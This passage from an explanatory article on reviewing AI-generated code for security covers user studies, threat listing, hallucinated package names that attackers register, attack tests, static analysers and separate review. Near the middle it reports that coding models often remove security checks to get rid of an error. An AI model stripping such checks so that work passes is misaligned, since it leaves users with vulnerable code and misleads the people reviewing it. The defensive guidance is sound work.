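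Participants who put more work into their prompts did better. They supplied function declarations or helper functions, rephrased their requests and adjusted the assistant's settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied the output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed the temperature gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Participants who repeatedly used the assistant's output as their next prompt were less likely to end with a secure answer. Of the secure answers, 87% differed considerably from anything the assistant had written.

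None of this proves that better prompting caused the better code. A more experienced programmer is likely to write fuller prompts, explore the settings and notice flaws. Perry and colleagues acknowledge this for the settings. Still, only 1% of prompts mentioned security, even though the researchers had told participants that the problems were security-related.

A second experiment found a smaller effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that Sandoval and colleagues had people write C code and found only 10% more security bugs among those with an assistant. The two results may not conflict, since Perry and colleagues also saw no clear harm on their C task. Both experiments used models older than ChatGPT, and no later study seems to have repeated them with a current agent, so the size of the effect today is unknown. Professionals may also be less trusting than students.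 In an industry survey cited in the same work, 56.4% said insecure suggestions were common.

Overconfidence matters because overconfident users check less of the code. If an assistant halves the number of flaws but leads its users to check only a quarter as much of the code, more flaws could reach the finished program than before.

### Before anyone runs the code

Reviewing code that lets a website's customers download their invoices starts before the code is written, with a list of threats that covers who can send input and what they could gain. A stranger might request a file outside the invoice folder, a customer might request somebody else's invoice, and either might request a million files. The best support for starting this way comes from Kabanov's experiment, in which listing threats helped far more than a general reminder. The model wrote the list in that experiment, so a person can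 correct the model's list instead of writing one.

A threat left off the list gets no defence, and some of the information needed to write the list isn't in the code. Andrew Wesie of the security company Theori told Help Net Security that preventing overload requires knowing how many requests a service should expect. Only someone who knows the business can supply that number.

The request can then name a specific defence against each threat, such as resolving symbolic links before comparing directories, checking on every request that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, and refusing more than 20 downloads a minute. The password generator that Khoury and colleagues got by asking for 80 bits of entropy is a small example of how precision can help. But a precise request covers only the defences it names. The repaired login program, for example, had good password storage but also an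 apparent SQL injection flaw. Kabanov's planning notes are a reason to check that the code contains each defence.

The reviewer then checks the dependencies, which are packages of ready-made code that a program downloads by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes invent a package name that sounds right. Several of the programs that Khoury and colleagues received needed libraries that the researchers couldn't find, including one for searching text with a time limit. Installation fails if nobody has registered the invented name, but an attacker can register it and upload malicious code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites the security researcher Lanyado, who found that developers install packages whose names an assistant had invented.

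The reviewer should check who publishes a package, how old it is and whether its source code and documentation match what the program needs. Checking only that the package exists isn't enough, because the attacker's package exists too. The reviewer has to do this before installing the package for the first test, since installation can run code from it. An attacker's package might even provide the promised functions and so pass every functional test.

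Agents make this check easier to miss because they can install packages themselves, whereas an assistant that only suggests code leaves a person to run the installation command. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of such risks, lists fake packages among the familiar weaknesses that cause direct harm when agents act on them. A developer can require approval for every new package or allow only those on an approved list. Neither measure protects against a flaw in a genuine package or an attacker who takes one over.

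### Tests and scans

The reviewer runs functional tests first because security instructions can break the code, as they did for Sonnet 5.5. Attack tests based on the list of threats come next. For the invoices, one test requests a file in a neighbouring folder with a similar name, another follows a symbolic link out of the folder, and a third logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. If any of these attacks succeeds, the reviewer has a firm reason to reject the code.

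The reviewer can also return the failing input to the model and ask for a repair, a cycle Khoury and colleagues recommend. This fixed fewer than half of the flawed programs in their experiment, so the reviewer has to repeat the tests after each repair. A repair can also remove earlier defences. Money.bg's *Бизнесът масово прехвърля програмирането на AI* reports that researchers at Columbia University found that coding models often remove security checks to get rid of an error.

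Code that passes a set of security tests may still be vulnerable to attacks they don't cover. A participant in the study by Perry and colleagues tested a C function for correctness and missed three problems, including a buffer one character too short for the text it had to hold. If the same model writes the code and the tests, the tests may omit the same attacks the code fails to guard against.

A static analyser can look for known dangerous patterns that nobody thought to test for. It is quick and consistent, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the code is secure. If 60% of working programs are vulnerable, a clean CodeQL scan lowers the probability of a flaw only to 55%, based on the rates Le and colleagues measured.

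Warnings also need checking, because about half the security issues flagged in Kabanov's study were false positives. At that rate, a team that receives 40 warnings a day and spends ten minutes on each would lose more than three hours a day to false ones, and people under that pressure start to dismiss warnings without reading them. Analysers are also poor at detecting missing code, such as an absent check of who owns an invoice.

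### A separate review, and what people should keep

A separate review gives the code to a reviewer who did not write it, either a person or a model in a new session. Kabanov found that a review modestly raised the share of code that was both secure and working, from 43–49% to 47–56%. Asking only "Is this secure?" can fail, as it did when ChatGPT wrongly answered yes about the zip program. A better instruction lists the threats and asks, for each one, which lines prevent it and what input might get past them, so that a person can check the answer.

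The steps catch more flaws together when they don't all miss the same ones. If tests, a scan and a review each catch half of the flaws independently, one flaw in eight gets through, but if all three catch the same half, the other half gets through. Using a different model for the review might make the mistakes less alike, though Kabanov's figures don't show whether it does.

Wesie thinks automated tools have to review generated code line by line, because there is too much of it for people to read. He would keep people on threat models, high-level architecture and product decisions. The flaws in agent-built applications support this division of work. Models have become good at avoiding flaws visible in a single line, and Theori found that the remaining flaws often depended on the whole system. Money.bg reports that every finished application in DryRun's test had the same four kinds of authentication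 flaw, including no protection against repeated password guessing.

A person should decide who may see which invoices. Customers may see their own, but perhaps an accountant may see a whole company's, and a former employee should lose access on the day they leave. No model can reliably infer these rules from "let customers download their invoices", and a tester who doesn't know them can't tell whether a successful download was an attack. The person can also decide where the program enforces the rules. If every download address has its own check, the agent has to remember to add one each time. A single check shared by all requests is easier to review, because the reviewer only has to read it closely and confirm that no request can avoid it.
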